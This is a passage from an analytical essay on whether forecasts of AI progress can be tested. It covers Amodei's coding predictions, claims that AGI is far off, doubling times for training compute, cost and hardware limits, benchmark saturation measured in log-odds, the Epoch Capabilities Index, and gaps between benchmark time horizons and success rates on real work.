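Other figures have the same limits. A pull request can be trivial, or nobody may accept it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that the real productivity gain is unclear. A few months earlier, Amodei told Patel that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15–20% overall.

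Even a real productivity gain in software development would be hard to see in national statistics. If software development were 3% of the economy and became 20% more productive, national productivity would rise by about 0.6%. Spread over two or three years, that increase would be indistinguishable from normal yearly variation.

### "The next model will fix it"

In March 2025, Amodei listed tasks that programmers would still have to do, such as deciding what an app is for and whether its design is secure. He then predicted that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems" (transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Because "eventually" gives no date, no particular model's failure at these tasks can disprove the prediction.

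Still, optimists have a good record. Carlini says that when somebody has proposed simple tasks that no model could do, a model has usually done them within months. Carlini offered to write a paper with any sceptic who had such a set of tasks, then wait a year or two to see whether models could do them, and put the chance that they would succeed at 70%.

The claim is testable if it is about a rate. Suppose an optimist expects each new model to fix half of the old one's failures, and lists 20 current failures. If the failures are independent, the chance that 15 or more remain after the next release is about 2%, so that result would count heavily against the claim. But if the optimist makes a new list after each release and leaves out whatever wasn't fixed, no result can count against it.

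Patel has a good candidate for the list. He says models do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, and that he can't coach them to improve as he could a human employee. Asked when an AI would be as good as a video editor with six months on the job, Amodei guessed one to three years, at about even odds, and was at least 95% confident that it would happen within ten. This is a much better claim than "eventually", although we wouldn't learn much if a guess made at even odds turned out to be wrong.

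### "A new paradigm will be needed"

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from "a very different AI paradigm" that works more like the brain, rather than from large language models. Byrnes isn't dismissing AI risk, but other people make the same claim to argue that AGI is too far off to worry about, and that conclusion needs a date.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) supplies a date by applying Lindy's law to the gaps between breakthroughs. Under that law, a wait has a 25% chance of ending within another third of the time it has already lasted. Transformer-based language models date from 2017, nine years before the post, so there is a 25% chance of a comparable advance within three years. If AGI needs something as big as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance of that advance within a little over five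 years.

These numbers depend on what counts as a paradigm. The same post also lists reasoning models, from 2024, as a landmark. If the count starts there, the 25% point is only eight months away. Someone who said in 2023 that AI needed a new paradigm could claim that reasoning models were that paradigm, while a believer in scaling could call them a continuation of the old one.

The post also argues that if language models stop improving, companies will spend a few months trying new paradigms, and progress will then resume from where it left off, at the same rate. A plateau in language models therefore wouldn't count against the forecast by itself, but a stall of several years in AI progress would.

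The sceptic's claim is strongest when it names a missing ability. Patel names learning on the job, and doubts that AI will change the world enormously without it. Amodei thinks existing methods may be enough, and that there is a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two anyway. They could settle this if they agreed beforehand which methods count as existing.

### "That is not real intelligence"

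Around 2021, Carlini was fairly certain that language models would "cap out at just being some simple statistical next token predictor". This was a version of the complaint that AI only imitates intelligence, but it included a testable prediction that the models wouldn't stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. They did, and Carlini admitted the mistake. That result could not have disproved the vaguer claim that the models didn't really understand.

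The complaint has a serious idea behind it. In 2019, the researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how many it has. By that standard, language models are still poor learners in at least one respect, because they train on trillions of words, far more than any person sees. Amodei concedes this but suspects that it may not matter. So the sceptic could be right that models learn inefficiently but wrong about what they will be able to do. Carlini compares them to Stockfish, a program that beats every human at chess whether or not it "understands" the game.

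Carlini asks sceptics to write down the "minimum demo" that would impress them and look at it again in a year or two. It has to be a minimum because a solution to the hardest problem in mathematics would impress anybody. Without a written record, a sceptic can always decide after seeing a demo that the task didn't need intelligence.

### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made a dated claim in the same answer as the "little islands", on 10 March 2025. He thought that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote practically all of it.

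The forecast gives a level, "90 percent", and a deadline, "three to six months", which ended on 10 September 2025. It doesn't specify whose code counts as "the code", or whether "writing" includes code that nobody kept. The word "may" makes the second sentence almost impossible to refute, but some readers missed that word. A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) had Amodei saying that AI *will* be writing all code within a year.

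Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim about seven months after Amodei made it. The verdict depends on the reading:

| Reading of "the code" | Evidence | Correct by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | AI wrote 20–40% in most businesses, Fortune (2026) reported in January | No |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% in autumn 2025, by Redwood Research's estimate | No |
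| Any useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50%, but hard to measure | Unclear |
| Code merged by certain teams at Anthropic | About 90% on a minority of teams | Probably |

The first reading is the natural one, since Amodei was talking about programming in general. His later statements fit readings further down the table. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, then added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". By early 2026 he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places".

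Amodei's complaint that people misread him is better founded. Some treated the prediction as false because companies hadn't fired 90% of their programmers, but he had said in the same answer that programmers would still have work to do. He now calls the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion", much weaker than AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks.

The prediction was wrong, but not absurdly so. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Redwood Research read Amodei as giving the prediction about a 65% chance of coming true within six months. That leaves 35% for a miss, so even someone certain of a miss would have beaten him by a likelihood ratio of only 2.9. One vague forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster, and their willingness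 to admit the miss may be better evidence.

### No AGI on 1 January 2030

In April 2025, a sceptic posted a prediction that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI, and that AGI would "still not be imminent". The date is exact, and a single AGI before then would refute the first half. The second half makes the prediction bolder, because the sceptic would still be wrong if AGI arrived in February 2030.

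The prediction is hard to falsify because the post gave no test for "AGI" or "imminent" and didn't name a judge. "Imminent" could mean within months or within a decade. Gary Marcus and OpenAI's Greg Brockman already disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, so the prediction still stands by Marcus's standard but failed more than three years early by Brockman's.

In the discussion below the post, the sceptic was more specific. A high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy, would show some progress towards AGI, and several more years of low scores would show that progress was slow. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system was an AGI. The sceptic wrote that a better sign would be AI replacing people in several kinds of job that nobody can reduce to step-by-step instructions. This test could decide the argument in 2030 if the sceptic listed those jobs and set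 the share of the work that AI had to take over.

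## Training compute: how start date and sample change the trend

Claims about training compute are easier to test than claims about "real intelligence", partly because two people with the same records should count roughly the same number of operations. Even so, published estimates of compute's doubling time range from 3.4 months to more than two years, mostly because analysts included different models and started their trends at different dates.

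### Two lines from the same starting point

The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's May 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually called "AI and Compute". OpenAI picked 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose published details allowed an estimate within a factor of two or three. The series ran from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. Over that period, training compute rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. A 2019 addendum found that before 2012 it had doubled only about every two years.

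Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010.

Doubling every 3.4 months multiplies training compute by about 11.5 each year, while doubling every six months multiplies it by four. Over eight years, the two extrapolations differ by a factor of about 4,800. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Eight years later, in October 2025, the largest training run would have taken about 5 × 10³¹ operations at the faster rate and about 10²⁸ at the slower one.

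In September 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI listed was still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The faster line was too high by a factor of nearly 100,000, and the slower one by a factor of 20. The true record is probably higher, since OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-6 Astra. But even Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ for Claude Mythos Preview is only a tenth of the slower line's value.

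OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually. It wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but it never forecast that the trend would last eight more years.

### Moving the start date

The six-month line did badly partly because it started from AlphaGo Zero, which was far above the trend for its time. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020 instead, it gives about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations for July 2025, which is close to the estimate for Grok 4. Four models are enough to show how much the choice matters:

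| From | To | Growth in compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 300,000 times | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 2 times | 31 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 1,700 times | 5.7 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 3,300 times | 7.9 months |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 1 billion times | 5.1 months |

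Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis in which Alex Lyzhov said that growth in training compute had stalled by 2020. He calculated that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was accurate but a poor forecast of later growth.

The end date matters just as much. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their larger dataset to roughly the period OpenAI had covered, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. So compute did grow that fast for about five years before slowing, and OpenAI's small sample wasn't the main problem.

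### Which models count

Sevilla and colleagues instead thought that a separate class of very large models had appeared in late 2015, when companies began spending far more on single projects, and that OpenAI had mixed these with ordinary models. In their view, the training compute of ordinary models kept doubling about every six months, while that of the large models started much higher and doubled about every ten months.

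In "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning", Sevilla and colleagues say they first decided by eye which models looked unusually large, then chose a statistical threshold that would select them. Other thresholds gave similar doubling times, between 10 and 12 months, but that doesn't show that large models were a separate class, and they said they weren't confident of it. Their trend line for large models reached about 8 × 10²³ operations in early 2022. Extended to March 2023, it gives 2 × 10²⁴, a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. They had suggested that the slower growth among large models might be noise, and that now looks like the better explanation.

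Another option, for those interested in the most powerful systems, is to count only the models that set a new record. Sevilla and colleagues advise against this because outliers dominate. A series of records also can't show a decline, only a pause.

Excluding outliers can also change the trend. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by compute when they came out. It excluded AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master because most of their compute had gone into playing simulated games to generate training data. Frontier compute after 2018 grew by a factor of 4.2 a year without those two programs and 3.3 with them. The exclusion was reasonable in 2024 but would be harder to defend now that developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning for language models, which also train on attempts they generate themselves.

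The training compute of notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024, more than twice the rate for notable models of all kinds. But language models started small and were catching up with the largest models of any kind. Growth among the ten largest language models slowed to a factor of about five a year after mid-2020, once they had caught up.

### Steady, slowing and speeding up

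The 2024 update can support three incompatible stories:

| Story | Models | Line fitted | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | All notable models since 2010 | One straight line | 4.1 times, against about 4 in the 2022 analysis |
| Slowing | The ten largest at any time | A bend in January 2018 | 4.2 times after the bend, against 5.3 for a single line |
| Speeding up | All notable models since 2010 | A bend in December 2018 | 5.6 times after the bend, against 4.1 for a single line |

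The first and third rows use the same models. In each case, a computer tried many dates for the bend and kept the one that fit best. This gives the bent line an advantage, because with enough dates to choose from, one will probably fit well by luck. Epoch AI penalised the bent lines for their extra parameters and repeated each fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data. The line with a slowdown among the largest models scored best in every resample. The line with a speed-up among notable models scored best in 42%, so the data neither supported the speed-up nor ruled it out.

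The slowdown was therefore real, although it could have happened at any time from late 2016 to mid-2019. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also found that growth had slowed, but its *Summary of Scaling AI* went further and said that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing too. Epoch AI recommended planning for growth of four to five times a year, which has held up much better.

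In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave fivefold yearly growth in training compute for leading language models. The difference between this and the 2024 figure of 4.2 does not establish an acceleration, because the samples are different and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Some choices matter less. When Epoch AI broke the growth down into more chips, better chips and longer runs, it got similar slopes for the top 5, 10 or 15 models, and for start dates from 2017 to 2019. A fairer test is what an analyst could have predicted in mid-2020. Until then, training compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 a year for frontier models. Extended from GPT-3 to July 2025, those rates give 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 5.8 × 10²⁷ operations. Grok 4's training compute is between these two predictions, which differ by a factor of 50.

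### Compute that companies don't disclose

Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates it from chips and training time where it can, and otherwise sometimes infers it from benchmark scores. Estimates inferred from benchmark scores can't be used to test whether compute explains those scores, because they already assume that it does.

Epoch AI extrapolated from its database to project that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations of training compute by the start of 2027. The first to do so was Grok 3, in February 2025. The count includes only models whose compute can be estimated, so it could fall short of the projection either because companies built fewer large models or because they disclosed too little about them.

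But hardware limits how large a secret run could have been. The largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, the site would need roughly 2,500 years to do the 5 × 10³¹ operations that the 3.4-month trend implied for October 2025. It could do the 10²⁸ operations of the six-month trend in about six months. A secret run could therefore, in principle, have matched the six-month trend but not the 3.4-month one.

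### What "training compute" and "Moore's law" refer to

Training compute figures normally cover only the final training run. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included, because its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to stay on the GPT series' earlier trend. The trend therefore broke in August 2025 for OpenAI's numbered models but continued for its total use of compute.

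Moore's law has the same problem. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. In 1975, he revised this to every two years. Sevilla and colleagues define the law as a doubling of transistor density, and note that people often simplify it to a doubling of performance. These measures rose together for decades and then diverged. For example, clock speeds stalled while the number of transistors kept growing. People could then say that Moore's law had ended or that it still held, depending on which measure they meant. A forecast about training compute should likewise specify whether it covers the final run or the whole development budget.

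### A cost limit forecast in 2022

Physical and financial constraints limit how long a compute trend can continue, and analysts can estimate when it would reach them. In the CSET report *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) did this for the 3.4-month doubling trend from OpenAI's analysis of the same name. They calculated that, if the trend continued at the prices of the time, one training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have done so.

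Changing their assumptions moved their dates only slightly. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of following the trend would still overtake US output by May 2027. They also estimated that by December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If they had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, that date would be only about a year later, because a tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings and each takes 3.4 months.

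The report correctly predicted that the trend would break. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used roughly an eightieth of the compute that the report's trend line implied. But this was a weak test, since staying on the trend would have required somebody to spend a country's annual output on one model. The trend had also broken before the report was written. The report describes it as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but its own figure of a 600,000-fold increase since AlexNet works out at a doubling every 4.8 months. It also says that GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend line implied.

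Lohn and Musser also predicted, with less certainty, that progress would come to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on scaling up compute. Algorithms did improve a great deal, as GPT-5 showed. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, so developers clearly kept scaling up. Lohn and Musser had shown that growth of 11.5 times a year was unaffordable, but not whether growth of five times a year would be unaffordable too.

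The growth in training compute has been affordable so far, partly because costs rise more slowly than compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5 times a year. Because chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, spending 3.5 times as much buys roughly five times the compute.

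### Limits before 2030

Epoch AI says current trends appear set to continue through 2030. If that includes training compute growing fivefold each year from Grok 4, the largest training run at the end of 2030 would take about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. That is a demanding forecast, and people can check parts of it well before then.

The first limit on compute growth is the length of training runs. Runs for leading models have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI, but beyond about nine months a developer would usually do better to wait for newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects runs to reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then slow from 5x to about 3.6x per year.

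Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but they would need data centres to house them. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that could host a record run in 2028 are already visible in the satellite images and permits that Epoch AI uses to track construction. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. Nine months at that rate comes to about 4 × 10²⁸ operations. The fivefold trend requires about 9 × 10²⁸ by October 2028, so staying on it would probably take several sites working together or lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster.

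Chip supply is a looser limit for now. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Training compute can grow faster than chip supply for a while, because most AI compute doesn't go to the leading labs, by Epoch AI's estimate. But a nine-month run of 3 × 10³⁰ operations would need about 240 times the capacity of Colossus 2, and at the current rate chip sales would grow only about 45-fold by the end of 2030. That run would need about five times the share of the world's chips that Colossus 2 has today. This may be possible, since AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide and the largest sites draw only about one each, but training compute couldn't keep outgrowing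 chip supply for many years after that.

Money may run short sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would then have to borrow or draw on savings. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in that quarter. Four more years at that rate would take it to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of the US economy, so the rate will almost certainly fall before 2030. If spending doubled each year instead, it would reach about $640 billion a year over the same four years, which is enormous but not obviously impossible.

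## Benchmarks that fill up and yardsticks that change

Training compute has no built-in upper limit, but most benchmark scores can't exceed 100%. These scores have to flatten as AI systems approach the maximum, however fast the systems are improving, so flattening alone is not evidence that progress has slowed.

### Steady progress on a percentage scale

The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the score written as a fraction. A system that solves 75% of a benchmark has three successes for every failure, so its odds are 3. Odds have no upper limit, and neither does their logarithm, the log-odds.

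Suppose that a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard and that the odds of the best AI system triple every year. The log-odds then rise by the same amount each year (ln 3, or about 1.1). The last two columns show what happens if the log-odds start rising twice as fast after year 4:

| Year | Score, steady progress | Gain in points | Score, pace doubles after year 4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
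| 0 | 1.2% | | 1.2% | |
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.4 | 3.6% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 10% | 6.4 | 10% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 25% | 15 | 25% | 15 |
| 4 | 50% | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 5 | 75% | 25 | 90% | 40 |
| 6 | 90% | 15 | 98.8% | 8.8 |
| 7 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 99.9% | 1.1 |

The scores form an S-curve even though progress is steady. Even when the pace of progress doubles, the yearly gain drops from 40 points to about one. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which straightens the middle of the curve, but the top still flattens.

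The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* corrects one error about bounded scores but then makes this one. It replies to Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who fitted exponential curves to four benchmarks scored in percentages. The post is right that an exponential is the wrong shape for them. Mollick's curve for one of the four, GDPval, which compares AI systems' work with that of human professionals, reached 87% on 5 March 2026 and was doubling every 237 days. It would have passed 100%, the maximum possible score, around 21 April.

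But the post also takes the S-shape of the scores as evidence that AI is improving more slowly, noting that GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2 by only 12 points on GDPval, the smallest gain between successive models on the chart. Those 12 points took the score from about 71% to 83%, which doubled the odds in roughly three months. Starting from 50%, the same doubling would have added 17 points. The post is right that anyone who takes a metric seriously must take its ceiling seriously too, but this ceiling exists because a score can't exceed 100%, however capable the model is.

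Log-odds are less useful very close to the top, because answer keys contain mistakes. In 2024, Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the exam benchmark, had errors. If a system gets all of those marked wrong, it can't score above 93.5%. An improvement from 96.4% to 98.8% on the sound questions would then appear as a rise from 90.1% to 92.4% overall, and the measured log-odds would rise only about a quarter as much as they should. Sceptics looking for a slowdown would find better evidence in benchmarks where scores are mid-range, because the ceiling couldn't explain a best score that stayed at 50% for a year.

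### From MMLU to unsolved mathematics

When AI systems have nearly solved a benchmark, researchers usually build a harder one out of tasks that current systems fail. This way of choosing tasks gives optimists and sceptics opposite impressions, and it would do so even if progress were half as fast. Progress looks endless to an optimist who compares successive benchmarks, because scores on each one climb from near zero. Sceptics who look only at the newest benchmark see AI failing most of it, as they would have in 2021.

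| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 86% (March 2023) |
| MATH, competition problems | March 2021 | 7% | 50% (June 2022), 95% (September 2024) |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | November 2023 | 39% | 78% (September 2024), about 94% (March 2026) |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | November 2024 | under 2% | 25% (December 2024), 40% (December 2025) |
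| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many fields | January 2025 | under 10% | under 40% (March 2026) |

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who made MMLU, wrote that a high score would require extensive world knowledge and problem-solving ability. GPT-4 came close to their estimate of expert performance, about 90%. Few people would deny that GPT-4 had extensive world knowledge, but "problem-solving ability" was too vague for the score to show whether GPT-4 had it.

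"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) estimated, from the way scores rose with model size, that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on the benchmark. It concluded that the field would probably need new algorithms. Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva reached 50% with 540 billion parameters. The estimate had extrapolated percentages from the flat bottom of an S-curve, where even fast progress adds only a few points. The conclusion is harder to judge, because believers in scaling and sceptics can disagree about whether Minerva used new algorithms. It was a conventional language model, but Google had trained it further on scientific text, had it write out its reasoning, and took a vote among many answers.

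GPQA was designed to provide questions for experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Experts scored 65% in their own fields, and OpenAI's o1 passed that within a year of the benchmark's release. This doesn't contradict any claim made for GPQA, which wasn't presented as a test of general intelligence.

The mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest FrontierMath problems to resist AI for several years at least. A month after the benchmark's release, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 25%, although Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, later measured about 10% for the version OpenAI sold. Tao's forecast looked poor by the end of 2025, but he didn't specify how many problems AI would have to solve to prove him wrong. Epoch AI has since added a harder tier, and then a set of problems that no human had solved.

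Humanity's Last Exam was the most careful. It said in advance that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself indicate AGI or the ability to do research independently. Repeating that after the exam is solved would not be changing the standard. It also said models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. On Mollick's chart, none had reached 40% by March 2026, although xAI had reported just over 50% for a version of Grok 4 on the text-only questions.

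The hardest tests of late 2026 have no answer key, so there is no percentage score to saturate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Progress at this level depends partly on how fast people and proof checkers can review the work.

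Combined scores have the replacement problem too, though it is less visible. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's new model 53 on the firm's Intelligence Index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The comparison is fair because all three scores are on the same index. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* shows that the index was version 4.3.2, which combines ten tests, four with their own version numbers. This version includes Humanity's Last Exam but not MMLU, MATH, GPQA or FrontierMath. A 53 on a later version could represent quite different abilities.

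Replacing a solved benchmark is legitimate if the people doing it say beforehand when they would stop. François Chollet set such a stopping point in December 2024, after o3 scored up to 88% on the first version of ARC-AGI. He denied that o3 was an AGI, and said AGI would have arrived once nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under that rule, each new version of ARC-AGI tests whether such tasks still exist. The rule is strict, though, because an AI that surpassed people at nearly everything would still not count as AGI if it had one odd weakness.

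### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks on a single scale, so that a new one can take over from a saturated one without breaking the series. It uses item-response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who have taken different exams. The model for a system's score on a benchmark is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of values together, choosing those that best reproduce the known scores. Systems with scores on two benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If systems that get 50% on GPQA get only 5% on FrontierMath, FrontierMath must have a higher *D*. The comparison is most reliable when some systems have middling scores on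 both.

The units are arbitrary because different sets of numbers give identical predictions. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling every C and D has no effect on the predictions if every a is halved. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the index isn't tied to anything outside the benchmarks, such as human working time. This lets it combine many kinds of test but makes it harder to interpret.

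A claim that progress has become "twice as fast" stays true if every score is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same number added to it, but it may not stay true if the scale is changed nonlinearly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's time horizon triples with every 10 ECI points, and that the best system gains 10 points one year and 20 the next. On the ECI, progress is twice as fast in the second year. If the horizon starts at 1 hour, it rises to 3 hours and then to 27, so the gain in hours is twelve times as large in the second year as in the first.

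There is some reason to choose ECI points over hours. When the ECI rises at a constant rate, the log-odds on any fixed benchmark do too. "Twice as fast" therefore means that the log-odds rise twice as fast, which people can check on any benchmark that stays neither too easy nor too hard throughout the period.

### The bend in April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the record ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterward, a rate 1.85 times as high. The analysis covers 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Epoch AI dated the change much as it had for training compute, by trying 5,000 possible dates and keeping the one that fit best.

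Epoch AI again penalised the bent line for its extra parameters, using two standard scores (lower is better). The bent line scored lower on both, with 43.6 against 48.8 on the Akaike criterion and 47.0 against 50.4 on the stricter Bayesian one. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on the Akaike criterion and 80% on the Bayesian one.

This is decent evidence of an acceleration, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Early scores are especially rough. The interval for the original GPT-4 is 18 points wide, which is more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch AI also penalised the bend fairly mildly, counting its date as one extra parameter, whereas some statisticians recommend counting a date found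 by searching as three. The Bayesian criterion would then favour the straight line, by 50.4 to 52.7 (lower is better), while the Akaike criterion would still favour the bend.

Epoch AI also compared the bend with only one alternative. It didn't test smooth exponential growth in the index, which would mean gradual acceleration with no date at which the trend changes. Its explanation for the timing, the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, fits a sudden change better than a gradual one. But the first reasoning model came out in September 2024, just after the end of the interval for the bend's date.

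Later scores offer a partial check. Gemini 3 Pro held the record in November 2025 with 154. Ten months later, the record would be about 167 at the faster rate, about 161 at the old rate, and 163 at the average rate for the whole period, about 11 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, which is closest to the faster rate's projection. But each score has an error of several points, so one more result isn't enough to distinguish a bend from a straight line.

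### Naam's comparison with real work

An acceleration on benchmarks matters much less if it doesn't carry over to work. Naam argues that it mostly hasn't. He used ECI scores to estimate the METR time horizons of recent models and compared them with data on how well AI handles research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times either company's figure.

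Those ratios are for matching models. Naam also compares the internal figures with the best model available on 1 September, which had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. The matched comparison is fairer, and the choice between the two changes the ratio about fourfold even though the workplace data are the same.

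The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. The Rundown AI gives its estimates of how often agents finished delegated tasks without help. The last two rows below come from fitting METR's kind of curve to those success rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
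|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes and hardly grew in seven months, which supports his claim that reliable performance on real work is improving slowly. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months but faster than its original estimate of seven. Progress on real work therefore looks nearly stagnant at 80% reliability but close to the benchmark trend at 50%. The 80% figures are much less certain, because they are extrapolated to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the data.

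Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives some support to Naam's view but doesn't establish how large the gap is. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. These findings would fit a horizon of nine minutes, but they would also fit a much longer one on a narrow range of tasks.

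Some of the gap arises because METR's human times are for people new to a project, while a company's researchers already know their own code and would finish sooner. A 12-minute job for one of them could take a newcomer an hour. METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, which would cover a 33-fold difference. The difference in growth rates is the more serious challenge, since METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it studied.

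An agent's success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. A single horizon averages over different kinds of task, so it can change when researchers delegate a different mix of work, as OpenAI's did between March and October. The success rates understate progress if researchers gave agents harder jobs as the models improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

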